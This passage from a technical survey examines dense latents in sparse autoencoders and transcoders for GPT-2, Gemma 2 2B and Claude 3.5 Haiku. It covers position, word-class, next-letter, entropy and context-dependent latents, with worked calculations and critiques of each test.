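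Their automated explanation method checks for absolute position by inserting a padding token at the beginning and testing whether the latent still fires. This works for a latent that responds only to the first token. It would probably miss a latent whose activation rises gradually with position, because moving the input by one position would hardly change that activation.

The bands in the first layer and the gradual latents in layer 8 come from the same GPT-2 model, but they do not show that it converts one into the other, because the autoencoders differ in training method and context length as well as layer. The two cases do show why "position latent" and "dense latent" are separate descriptions.

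### A correlation test on Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues looked for position latents among all the dense latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They used 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens and measured each token's distance from the last period, the last newline and the start of the context. These distances stand in for position in the sentence, the paragraph and the context.

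For each latent, they projected the residual stream onto its decoder direction and calculated how strongly this projection correlated with each distance. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces every value with its rank:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(d_i\cdot x),\; \operatorname{rank}(\text{distance})\big)$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the projection always rises with distance, though not necessarily linearly, and −1 means it always falls. They classified a latent as tracking position if $\rho$ was above 0.4 or below −0.4 for one of the distances.

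Latents for position in the sentence and the paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while latents for position in the context appeared throughout Gemma 2. A plausible reason is that the model determines sentence structure early and then uses other signals, but the correlations do not test this.

The context latents are the more surprising result for a model with rotary embeddings. The early-token effect that Ruscio and colleagues found does not seem large enough to explain them, at least if Gemma 2 resembles the models they studied. Suppose a projection is high on a share $w$ of tokens at one end of the context and varies at random within each of the two parts. The rank correlation then has size

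$$|\rho| = 3w(1-w)$$

A direction that is high only on the first 25 of 1,024 tokens scores 0.07. To reach 0.4, a direction of this kind must stay high for at least the first 162 tokens, or 16% of the context. The context latents must therefore follow position over a long stretch, or their activations must keep falling slowly with little noise, as in the example of evenly spread attention.

The cutoff is also fairly permissive. At $\rho = 0.4$, distance accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so most of the variation in the projection could come from something else. Sun and colleagues chose the cutoff after seeing groups of latents that clearly stood apart from the rest, and the examples they show visibly track position. This supports the classification of the strongest cases but is weaker support for classifying latents that barely pass.

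They used projections because a direction might carry position even below the latent's firing threshold. This is a sensible way to study the direction, but projections are less directly related to how often the latent fires. A projection could track position across all tokens even if the few values above the threshold depended mainly on the type of text. The label "position latent" would then fit the direction better than the tokens on which the latent fires.

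The counts also overstate how many position signals there are. The two latents in an antipodal pair have correlations with position that are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a single line in the residual stream can be counted as two position latents.

### Position signals that the correlation misses

Rank correlation detects latents whose activation mostly rises or mostly falls with position. In a 1,024-token context, a latent that fired at only 13 positions would score at most 0.04, even if position predicted its firing perfectly. This hardly matters in a search limited to dense latents, because such a latent would fire too rarely to be included. A more serious problem is that a latent that fires across a wide band in the middle of the context could be active on 30% of tokens and still score about zero.

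A cutoff on $\rho$ can also miss signals that repeat. A projection that followed two cycles of a sine wave along the context would have a $\rho$ of at most 0.375, just under the cutoff, and four cycles would give at most 0.19. GPT-2 appears to contain such signals. In an informal analysis of TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, the average activation at each position oscillated about twice over the context in most layers and about four times in layers 1–3. Removing or shuffling the position embeddings eliminated the pattern. The author suggested that a distinct set of position features in the early layers might produce the faster oscillation, but called this speculative.

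That analysis averaged over latents, so it does not show that any particular dense latent oscillates. Gemma 2 also has no position vectors that could produce such a pattern. Still, a low correlation does not rule out position as an explanation for a dense latent. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* presents a method for finding position features that do not simply rise or fall, and compares them with automated explanations to find where the explanations are wrong. Plotting an individual latent's average activation against position would be enough to reveal most of these patterns.

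### Sentences, paragraphs and the words that open them

Sentence position and paragraph position are hard to separate because new paragraphs usually begin with new sentences. In the first sentence of a paragraph, each token is nearly the same distance from the last period as from the last newline.

If every paragraph has $m$ sentences of equal length, the rank correlation between a token's position in its sentence and its position in its paragraph is $1/m$. In two-sentence paragraphs, a latent that tracked sentence position perfectly and ignored paragraphs would therefore have a correlation of 0.5 with paragraph position, enough to pass both tests. In three-sentence paragraphs, the correlation would be 0.33, and the latent would pass only the sentence test. Some overlap is inevitable because web pages contain many short paragraphs.

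Sun and colleagues found that latents that correlated strongly with one distance tended to correlate strongly with the other. This was one of the most common ways for a latent to meet two of their definitions. Their overview of the layers counts these latents only as sentence-tracking, so it probably understates how many track paragraphs.

Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these latents are mixtures. Without noise, a latent that gave equal weight to position in the sentence and position in the paragraph would correlate with each at about 0.8 in three-sentence paragraphs, whereas a pure sentence latent would correlate at 1 with sentence position and 0.33 with paragraph position. Real correlations are lower and paragraph lengths vary, so a latent with similar correlations for both could be a mixture or could track just one. A mixture of this sort would be a mild form of polysemy, because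 the two positions are closely related and a short description could cover both.

Periods and newlines are also imperfect markers of sentence and paragraph boundaries. Periods occur in abbreviations and decimals, and many sentences end with a question mark. Newlines often only format the text. To check whether a paragraph latent (number 8680 in layer 5) was merely responding to newlines, Sun and colleagues inserted extra ones into a passage. The latent still responded to the beginnings of the real paragraphs and did not respond to the artificial breaks.

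This is good evidence that the latent does not count tokens since the last newline, but weaker evidence that it measures distance from the start of a paragraph. A latent for newly introduced topics could produce the same result, because the first sentence of a paragraph often introduces a topic and an extra newline in the middle does not introduce another topic. A sentence latent in the same layer, number 4341, also fired strongly on topic sentences, which suggests that position and the role of a sentence are not fully separate there. The line counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, restart at each newline, including ones that researchers insert.

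Sentences often open with articles, pronouns and words such as "However", usually capitalized. A latent that responds to these words would be most active at the beginnings of sentences even if it did not track position. The formula above can estimate the size of this effect, with $w$ now the share of a sentence that its opening occupies. In a 20-token sentence, a latent that was high only on the first token would score about 0.14, well below the cutoff, while one that was high on the first four would score 0.48. The test therefore excludes latents that respond only to a capitalized first word, but not necessarily those that respond to typical opening phrases. To tell whether a latent responds to position or wording, researchers have to vary position while keeping the words fixed.

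Some latents may respond to both position and token type. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) describes position latents in a model that reads molecules written as strings of characters. As in Gemma 2, they were more prominent in early layers. One fired strongly on carbon atoms outside aromatic rings, and more strongly the later they appeared in the string. Another fired on symbols that close a branch of the molecule, mainly those early in the string.

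A latent that fires on one token type in only part of the context can be dense if that type is common. If the type makes up 40% of tokens and the latent fires on all of them in the second half of the context, its frequency is 20%. Its correlation with position over all tokens would be weak, because most tokens in the second half would not activate it. Token type would also only partly predict when it fires. Testing either one alone might leave the latent unexplained, even though the two together determine exactly when it fires.

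## Latents that track token classes or the model's output

Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make up roughly half of ordinary English text. A latent that fired on all of them and on nothing else would therefore fire on about half of all tokens. More generally, if a class makes up a share $c$ of tokens, and a latent fires on a share $r$ of that class and a share $e$ of all other tokens, its firing frequency is

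$$\nu = c\,r + (1-c)\,e$$

A perfect latent fires on every token in its class ($r = 1$) and on no others ($e = 0$), so its frequency equals the class's share of tokens. When the class is rare, errors can outnumber correct activations. If a class makes up 1% of tokens and its latent fires on all of them plus a tenth of all other tokens, the latent fires on 10.9% of tokens and is dense almost entirely because of errors.

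A latent for a single word can hardly be dense on ordinary text, because even "the" makes up only about 6% of English. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues studied latents that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, in six language models. Two-thirds of these latents responded to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and even a word ranked 1,000th makes up only about one token in 10,000. A token-class latent is dense because it activates on many different words.

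### A test with part-of-speech tags

Sun and colleagues compared the dense latents of Gemma Scope with the part-of-speech tags in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word is tagged. They merged the detailed tags into broad categories, for example by combining singular and plural nouns, and recorded which tokens each dense latent fired on in 10,000 sentences, or about 200,000 tokens.

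To measure how well a category predicted a latent's firing, they used the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random token on which the latent fires than to a random token on which it is silent, with ties counting as half. Here the predictor only answers yes or no, which simplifies the calculation. If $C$ means that a token belongs to the category and $F$ means that the latent fires,

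$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + P(C \mid F) - P(C \mid \text{not } F)}{2}$$

The AUC is 0.5 if the category is useless as a predictor and 1 if the latent fires on exactly the tokens in the category.

Single categories such as verbs, articles and prepositions were weak predictors, while nouns and proper nouns together were stronger. Sun and colleagues combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a group they call "meaningful words". For many dense latents in early layers, this group had an AUC of about 0.8.

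A latent for the whole group would produce the weak results seen for single categories. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words and 15% are verbs. If a latent fires on every meaningful word, whether a token is a verb would predict its firing with an AUC of only 0.65, even though the latent fires on every verb.

An AUC of 0.8 for the whole group is harder to interpret, because very different latents can reach it. The table shows hypothetical examples, which assume that half of all tokens are meaningful words and a quarter are nouns.

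| What the latent fires on | Firing frequency | Meaningful words among tokens where it fires | Meaningful words among tokens where it is silent | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every meaningful word | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 80% of meaningful words and 20% of other tokens | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Every noun | 25% | 100% | 33% | 0.83 |
| 30% of meaningful words | 15% | 100% | 41% | 0.79 |
| One noun that makes up 0.1% of tokens | 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |

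The latent with an AUC of exactly 0.80 tracks the whole class but gets one token in five wrong. The latent that fires on 30% of meaningful words never fires outside the class but misses most of it, so "meaningful words" would be too broad a description. Even a latent for a single noun would score about 0.75, the cutoff that Sun and colleagues use to classify a latent as a meaningful-word latent. They tested only dense latents, so one that rare would not appear in their results. But any dense latent that fires only on meaningful words would meet the cutoff, whatever else determines when it fires.

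The firing frequencies suggest that many of the early latents do not fire on most meaningful words. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the extra latents just above the 5% and 10% cutoffs in the first five layers to parts of speech. If half of all tokens are meaningful words, a latent that fires on 15% of tokens does not fire on at least 70% of meaningful words. Something besides word class must then determine when it fires, and the AUC does not indicate what.

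### Whether meaningful words are one concept

Sun and colleagues combined the categories only after no single category had reached a high AUC, so they could have fitted the label to the data. Their mapping has 19 named categories, which allow about half a million combinations, and the best of those would probably fit many latents fairly well by chance. But they did not search the combinations, and the group they chose is close to what linguists call content words, as opposed to function words such as articles and prepositions. Researchers at Anthropic used the same term for a very frequent latent in another model, so the category is probably not arbitrary.

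One antipodal pair in layer 2 consists of latent 15089, which fires on meaningful words, and latent 13092, which fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". Sun and colleagues count proper nouns as meaningful words, so the pair does not quite track the distinction between content words and function words. In layer 3, latent 7507 fires selectively on proper nouns, so "proper nouns" describes it better than "meaningful words".

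Whether such a group counts as one meaning also depends on how the model uses it. If later layers respond to the direction in the same way for a noun and an adverb, the latent has one meaning for the model, even if English has no exact name for it. Checking which tokens activate a latent is not enough to determine this.

### The ten densest latents in a dictionary of 30 million

Anthropic's content-word latent comes from a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the feedforward layers from that layer onward, with a separate decoder vector for each of those layers. In April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic examined the ten most frequently active latents in a 30-million-latent transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

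They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten latents. The densest fired on content words, and others fired on newlines and commas. One fired where a sentence was unlikely to end, and another fired where a sentence or clause could end.

These latents were the densest in the dictionary, but some may not pass the usual 10% cutoff. Commas make up about 5% of English prose, so a latent that fired on every comma and nothing else would fall below it. Numbers are even rarer in most prose, yet *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* includes latents for numeric data among those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The numeric latents might also fire on the text around the numbers, or the dataset might contain many tables and lists.

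Chen and Batson were surprised to find interpretable dense latents in such a large dictionary, because a general latent often splits into several specific ones as dictionaries grow (feature splitting). For example, a comma latent could split into separate latents for commas in lists, in dates and in program code. Sparsity encourages this, as in the earlier example of separate latents for birds and other animals. Since the dense latents had not split despite the room to do so, Chen and Batson suspected that all ten had some interpretable role.

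That inference seems too strong for the four unexplained latents. Splitting a latent helps only if the narrower latents predict the feedforward outputs better. If the model responds to every comma in the same way, splitting the comma latent wouldn't improve the predictions, so it stays whole and corresponds to a single operation. But a latent that corrects a constant error on many tokens would also stay whole, because splitting it wouldn't improve the predictions either. The six interpretations are also informal. Chen and Batson call them their best attempts and report no scores on new text.

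The geometry differs from that of dense autoencoder latents, most of which form antipodal pairs. Chen and Batson concatenated each latent's decoder vectors and compared the results across latents. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5, so they have partly the same effect on the model even though they fire on different tokens. The latents for unlikely and possible sentence endings had a similarity of −0.14, far from the −1 of an antipodal pair.

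These two results are compatible. An autoencoder may need antipodal pairs because its decoder directions describe the activation itself. A transcoder's decoder vectors describe what the feedforward layers add in response to an activation, and opposite conditions need not produce opposite responses. We can therefore infer little from the transcoder's lack of pairs about whether its dense latents track signed quantities.

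### Latents for the next token's first letter

The two sentence-ending latents concern what comes next as much as the current token. Sun and colleagues found a clearer case of this in layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. After this layer, only a final normalization and the unembedding remain. The unembedding is a matrix $W_U$ that turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores to probabilities. When latent $i$ fires, it changes the logits by approximately

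$$\Delta_{\text{logits}} \approx \frac{f_i(x)}{s(x)}\,W_U\,d_i$$

where $s(x)$ is the number by which the normalization divides the activation.

For each latent, they found the 100 tokens whose scores its decoder direction raised most and the 100 whose scores it lowered most. They called it an alphabet latent if at least 90% of the tokens in either set began with the same character, ignoring spaces. They found 114 alphabet latents, 21 of which were dense. These 21 made up 20% of the dense latents in the layer.

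An alphabet latent can look incoherent in excerpts because the words before "table", "Tuesday" and "to" have little in common. Its effect on the output is simpler, since it acts on tokens that start with a particular letter. A latent can therefore have a single meaning even when the text shows no visible pattern.

Most letters have several latents, some broader than others. One that fires on 16% of tokens affects short tokens starting with T, while another fires on 0.6% and affects tokens starting with "br". Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, possibly driven by how common the letter sequences are. But 93 of the 114 alphabet latents are not dense, so a latent doesn't need to fire often to have this kind of effect.

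The T latent fires on 16% of tokens and a similar latent for U on 11%, although far more words in English text begin with T than with U. If each latent fired only where a word beginning with its letter was likely to come next, these frequencies would differ much more, so the U latent must often fire where no such word is likely. In those places, it might lower the scores of U tokens, since the definition also covers latents that suppress a letter, or it might change them too little to matter.

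The logit formula gives the direction of the effect, but deciding between these explanations would require measuring the size of the effect on real text. The most affected tokens are mostly fragments and pieces of code, such as "TT" and "getR", so they do not show how strongly the latent affects ordinary words that start with the same letter.

### Latents that make the model more or less certain

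An even larger group of dense latents in layer 25 seems to affect predictions without favoring any particular token. The mechanism probably depends on directions that the unembedding scales to nearly zero. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ranked the directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how much the unembedding scales them. The scaling fell to almost zero at about the 755th of 768 directions. The remaining dozen or so form an effective null space, so adding a vector along them barely changes any logit directly.

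These directions can still affect the output because the final normalization divides the whole activation by its size. Write the activation as $u + v$, where $v$ lies in the null space and $u$ is perpendicular to it. With RMSNorm, the type of normalization used in Gemma 2, the logits are approximately

$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}\;W_U\,u}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}}$$

A longer $v$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities become more even, so the entropy of the prediction rises. For example, three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, and the entropy is 0.64 bits. If $v$ grows from zero to 1.73 times the length of $u$, the logits halve, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy rises to 1.20 bits.

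Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism on individual neurons in the last layer. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated this with the normalization scale held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six neurons that write mainly to the null space, the effect was much smaller with the scale fixed, so most of it must have passed through the normalization. They found similar neurons in several model families, including an early Gemma model.

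To look for latents with the same role, Sun and colleagues calculated what fraction of each encoder direction's length lay in the ten directions to which Gemma 2 2B's unembedding responds least. This fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the latents in layer 25. Three-quarters of the remaining latents were dense, and these dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* had already linked dense latents to this part of the unembedding.

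The cutoff of 0.2 is fairly low, since a latent that barely passes has only 4% (0.2²) of its squared length in the null space. This is still well above chance, because a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in the null space's ten directions.

For the causal test, Sun and colleagues used latents with a fraction above 0.3, taking one from each antipodal pair. They replaced the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction with a constant from the decoder bias, then measured how much the entropy of the model's predictions changed. They ran the test on 10,000 tokens of web text, with 50 randomly chosen latents for comparison. Ablating some of the null-space latents changed the entropy much more than ablating the random ones.

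Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing its direction lowered the model's entropy, but the change was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalization scale. The combined activation of this latent and its antipodal partner, 13748, correlated strongly with the model's entropy.

The frozen-scale test is good evidence that the pair affects certainty through the normalization. The correlation is weaker evidence because a longer null-space component raises entropy automatically. As in the retraining experiment, the control is weak because most randomly chosen latents probably account for little variance. Dense latents outside the null space would be a fairer comparison.

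The result for one pair does not extend to the whole group, since some of the other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these might track attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the context, that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. They base this on *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), which links the attention-sink signal to the null space.

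If that is correct, the lack of effect in layer 25 is unsurprising, because no attention layers come after it. The signal could be left over from earlier layers that did use it. One could test this by removing the same direction from an earlier layer and checking whether attention changes. Without such a test, we can't infer what these latents do from their alignment with the null space.

The alphabet test and the null-space test could both miss other effects on the output. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction toward or away from the overall distribution of tokens. A latent with this effect would change the scores of tokens with many different initials. Some of the unexplained dense latents might work this way, but Sun and colleagues do not report a test for it.

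### The pair along the first principal component

Some dense latents have a clear geometric description but no known meaning. Sun and colleagues found an antipodal pair along the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The pair had a cosine similarity above 0.75 with this component but had no obvious interpretation and did not fit any of their other classes.

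Changing the dictionary size or L0 of the layer 12 autoencoders didn't eliminate such frequent latents or produce many more of them. This makes sense because training favors frequent latents along any direction with enough variance, whether the variance comes from one property of the text or several.

A few unusual tokens could also determine where the first component points. If one token in 1,000 had a value of 100 along some direction and the other 999 had values of 1 or −1, that one token would contribute about ten times as much variance as the rest combined. The pair's direction would then depend on the unusual tokens, even though it fires mainly on ordinary ones. Recomputing the component without the most extreme tokens would show whether this happens.

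### How the classes change across layers

In Gemma 2 2B, the kinds of dense latents vary by layer. Token-class latents and those that track position in the sentence and paragraph are most common in early layers. The share of latents that are dense stays nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23, and many dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long passages. The share rises again in the last two layers, and alphabet and null-space latents appear just before the unembedding. The dense subspace of the last few layers also differs sharply from those of earlier layers.

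This order fits the model's task, which begins with the current token and ends with a prediction of the next. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern for latents that each respond to a single vocabulary item. Deleting such a latent in an early layer disrupted later layers, while deleting one in a late layer changed the output directly.

The tests may exaggerate the shift, however. Comparing a latent with the current token's part of speech works best in early layers, where the activation still depends mostly on that token. The alphabet test works best in the final layers, because it measures only the latent's direct effect on the logits. A middle-layer latent that caused later layers to raise the logits of words starting with T could fail both tests.

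Sun and colleagues' overview of the layers also undercounts token-class latents. If a latent meets several definitions, they assign it to the class whose test they trust most, and meaningful words rank above only the principal-component class. Many of these overlaps involved meaningful-word latents. They attribute the spikes in the first five layers to variation in autoencoder training, because the spikes disappear at higher cutoffs.

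Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents overall. In layer 25, alphabet and null-space latents could account for up to 60% of the dense latents there, but this figure includes null-space latents whose removal had no measurable effect on entropy.

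## When one frequent latent carries several meanings

Sun and colleagues could not explain more than half of the dense latents. Some of these may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, but excerpts alone cannot show which ones, because other latents, such as alphabet latents, can look just as incoherent.

At least three kinds of latent can appear to have several meanings. The hypothetical latent for both Socrates and Los Angeles is a true mixture. A latent that fires strongly on the first token of every text and weakly on scattered later tokens has one clear meaning plus a lot of interference. A latent that tracks casino facts in one news story and healthcare in another may have a meaning that depends on the context.

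### Mixtures of correlated features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features tends to merge components of correlated features, and that the merging gets worse as the number of latents decreases. They studied this in toy models and in autoencoders trained on language models. They call it feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction loss.

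A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $g_1$ and $g_2$, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. One latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present, and feature 2 has no latent. On tokens where the latent is silent, the decoder bias alone provides the reconstruction, and the best it can do is match the average of those tokens. On tokens where the latent fires, the bias and the latent together should match the average of those tokens. The latent therefore contributes the difference between the two averages:

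$$d = g_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\,g_2$$

If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent points along $g_1$. If feature 2 occurs on half of the tokens that have feature 1 and on a tenth of the others, the latent contributes $g_1 + 0.4\,g_2$, which is 22 degrees away from $g_1$. If the features occur together less often than chance, the second component is negative. The mixing comes entirely from the reconstruction error, since the calculation has no sparsity penalty. If feature 2 had its own latent, the best direction for the first latent would be $g_1$ again.

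Hedging can also make a latent fire more often. If the encoder uses the same mixed direction, feature 2 alone produces a pre-activation 40% as large as feature 1 alone. With a threshold below that level, the latent fires whenever either feature is present. If feature 1 occurs on 8% of tokens, the latent's frequency rises from 8% to 17%, which makes the latent dense. The excerpts that activate it most strongly would all contain feature 1, and many of the weaker ones would contain only feature 2.

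Chanin and colleagues consider it almost certain that autoencoders for language models are too narrow and that the features are correlated. But hedging can affect a latent of any frequency, so evidence of hedging does not show that dense latents in particular are mixtures.

### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. Suppose each of the two features now has its own latent, there is no decoder bias, and TopK allows only one latent to fire on each token. If the latents have the true feature directions, the autoencoder has to drop one feature on every token that contains both. It reconstructs the activations better if one latent, for example feature 2's, leans toward feature 1 by an angle $\theta$ and fires on every token with both features.

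Let $r$ be the share of feature 2's tokens that also contain feature 1. The average squared error on feature 2's tokens is

$$(1-r)\sin^2\theta + r\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2r}{1-r}$$

The best angle is 0.6 degrees if $r$ is 1%, 20 degrees if it is 30%, and 41 degrees if it is 80%. At 45 degrees, the latent would point along the sum of the two features. This mixing can happen even if the features are independent. In that case, $r$ is the frequency of feature 1, so a limit that is too tight mixes in common features much more than rare ones.

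The resulting latent would still appear to have a single meaning in excerpts, because it fires only on tokens that contain feature 2. But its decoder direction would add some of feature 1 each time it fires, even on tokens where feature 1 is absent.

A limit that is too loose allows the extra firings that the rotated axes in the earlier example need, so training no longer favors the true directions. One of the rotated latents then fires whenever either feature is present.

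Zhang and Wang looked for such latents in synthetic data with known concepts. They generated activations from 128 concepts and trained 105 autoencoders with 256, 512 or 1,024 latents. For each latent, they used half of the data to find the single concept, the "both of two" combination and the "either of two" combination that matched it best. They then measured the correlations on the other half. They compared the quarter of latents with the highest dominance (average share of the total activation) with the rest:

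| Latents | Best single concept | Best "both of two" | Best "either of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dominant quarter | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Other three quarters | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Both groups matched "either of two concepts" better than any single concept, as we would expect from mixtures. The search could favor pairs because there are 8,128 of them and only 128 single concepts. But measuring the correlation on separate data removes most of this advantage, and "both of two concepts" matched much worse with the same number of candidates.

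These dictionaries had at least twice as many latents as there were concepts, so a shortage of latents is not an obvious explanation. The wrong L0 might explain the result, since the autoencoders covered five levels of sparsity, but the averages combine all five. The result also concerns dominance, not how often a latent fires.

### Clear when strong, unclear when weak

Gao and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 Small that fires strongly on the first token and weakly, with no visible pattern, on others. The first position accounts for only 1.6% of tokens in their 64-token contexts, so if a first-token latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, at least 84% of its firings must be at other positions.

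Suppose a latent of this kind fires on 20% of tokens, and one in 13 of those firings is on a first token. It fires at strength 50 on first tokens and strength 1 elsewhere. A random sample of excerpts would look meaningless, because most would show weak firings. But first tokens account for 81% of the latent's total activation and 99.5% of its energy (the mean squared activation), so the strongest excerpts would suggest a single, simple meaning. Both samples are accurate, because most of the latent's firings are weak but most of what it adds to the reconstruction comes from the strong ones.

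Whether such a latent counts as monosemantic therefore depends on $\epsilon$, the activation at which Zhang and Wang treat a latent as firing. In the example, the latent is monosemantic if $\epsilon$ is 10 and polysemantic if $\epsilon$ is 0.5.

Weak activations can arise from superposition. If a latent's encoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with an unrelated feature, that feature at strength 10 produces a pre-activation of 1. Many unrelated features could weakly activate the latent this way. These weak activations may still be useful, since a latent can reduce the reconstruction error on a token without having a meaning there that a person would recognize. Quirke and colleagues suspect that weak activations carry information, because very frequent latents appeared when they made all activations binary.

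In the same study, the repetition latent and the first-token latent both have opposites that fire less often and appear uninterpretable. If the line through the repetition latent and its opposite represents how repetitive the text is, the opposite would fire on text with unusually little repetition. Excerpts from ordinary, varied prose would have little in common, so a reader would have no reason to notice that repetition is missing.

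The opposite latent might instead respond to unrelated features that happen to have a negative component along the line. If the line represents repetition, the projection onto it should fall steadily as the text becomes less repetitive, including in the range where the opposite latent fires. If the opposite latent only picks up this interference, the projection should stop tracking repetition in that range.

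The synthetic experiment also suggests that interference is common among dominant latents. Besides correlations, Zhang and Wang measured whether one concept was consistently present when a latent fired. If a concept is present in a share $p_c$ of all examples and in a share $r_c$ of those on which the latent fires, the score is

$$\frac{r_c - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

The score is 1 if the latent fires only when the concept is present, and 0 if the two are independent. The best concept for each latent was chosen on one part of the data, and the score was computed on another. Across six dictionary sizes from 128 to 1,024 latents, the average score was 0.08–0.09 for the most dominant quarter of latents and 0.10–0.11 for the rest.

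The most dominant latents correlated better with a single concept than the other latents did, but their firings were slightly less confined to one concept. Both results can hold because strong activations have a large influence on a correlation, while the score for how confined the firings are counts every firing equally. Latents that respond strongly to one or two concepts and weakly to many others would show this pattern.

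However, both groups scored very low. If a concept is present in 10% of examples, a score of 0.1 means that it is present in only 19% of the examples on which the latent fires. The difference between the groups is tiny compared with their distance from 1. Because the latents match the known concepts so poorly, the benchmark is an uncertain guide to autoencoders for real language models.

### A meaning that changes with the context

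The main candidates for latents with several meanings are the dense latents in the middle layers that stay active over long passages. Sun and colleagues compared each latent's average run of consecutive active tokens with the average expected if its activation on each token were independent of the others. For a latent active on 30% of tokens, the expected run is $1/(1-0.3)$, or about 1.4 tokens. Position explained some, but not all, of the long runs.

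The remaining latents often seemed to respond to a specific idea within one text, but to a different idea in another. Latents 7541 and 2009 are an antipodal pair in layer 12. In an article about a casino, 7541 fired on facts about the casino and 2009 on passages about the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. In layer 13, latent 15275 fired on children's mental health in one text and on a restaurant chain's promotions in another. Its opposite, 11449, fired on mentions of a podcast in the first text and on financial measures in the second.

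Automated explanations depended on context in the same way. A language model given five excerpts from the same text described latent 7541 specifically, for example as referring to a particular book series or band. When the five excerpts came from different texts, its descriptions were vague, such as references to named entities within a larger domain.

This difference is weak evidence by itself because, as Sun and colleagues note, an explanation based on one text can overfit that text for any latent. For example, five excerpts from an article about a band would all mention the band, even if the latent had nothing to do with it.

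They therefore tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. For each antipodal pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens that ended at a line break, and collected the phrases in it where each latent fired on at least five consecutive tokens.
2. The model wrote a continuation without any intervention. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether it was more like the phrases for one latent, more like those for the other, or unclear.
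3. They removed the component of the activation that lies along the pair and added one latent's direction, at twice the latent's earlier activation in that passage. They did this at the last token throughout generation.
4. They repeated the intervention for the other latent, and the judge assessed both steered continuations.

Their main measure was the share of correct flips. A flip occurs when the judge's verdict on the steered continuation differs from its verdict on the unsteered one, and it is correct if the new verdict matches the latent they steered toward. If steering only caused random changes between the two latents, about half of the flips would be correct. The share was 76.5% for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% for the layer 13 pair described above. In their overview of the layers, they count a pair as context-binding if more than 75% of its flips are correct.

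The reported results cover only pairs with at least 40 flips. If the flips were independent and random, 30 or more out of 40 would be correct only about once in a thousand tries, so the best pairs are unlikely to be accidents, even though they are the highest scorers among many. But the measure leaves out continuations whose verdict did not change, so steering could fail most of the time and still produce a high share of correct flips.

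The judge also assessed the continuations using phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, in layers 12–17, 2.4–5.1% of verdicts were unclear with phrases from the same text, compared with 53–80% with phrases from other texts.

### Context binding or a general property

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a place where the model stores whichever idea is currently active. On this view, the context determines which idea each end of the direction represents, so the direction has no fixed meaning. Later layers would then use the direction to tell which idea is active. They compare this with mechanisms that earlier research found for tracking which entities and attributes belong together in a text.

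If this is correct, such a latent is polysemantic across a whole dataset but has one meaning within each text. This would violate the usual assumption behind sparse autoencoders that each direction keeps the same meaning on all inputs. Splitting the latent into rarer ones would not help, because a list of all the ideas it had represented would leave out its function.

Alternatively, the latent may represent one general property that is hard to name. For example, latent 7541 might represent background information about a subject, which would fit both casino facts and healthcare. Latent 2009 might represent what the people involved are doing, which would fit both the search for a buyer and the press conference. This guess may be wrong, but it shows that two very different topics can share an abstract property.

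A general property could also produce the steering results. If the model is continuing an article about a casino, steering toward background information would produce more facts about the casino. A judge who saw phrases about the casino would recognize the match, while one who saw only phrases about healthcare would find no common topic and answer "unclear".

The rise in unclear verdicts therefore does not favor binding over a general property, but it does count against a fixed, concrete meaning. If a latent always represented bridges, phrases about bridges from other texts would still match a continuation about a bridge. The low rate of unclear verdicts with phrases from the same text is less informative, because a continuation usually shares its topic with the preceding passage even without steering.

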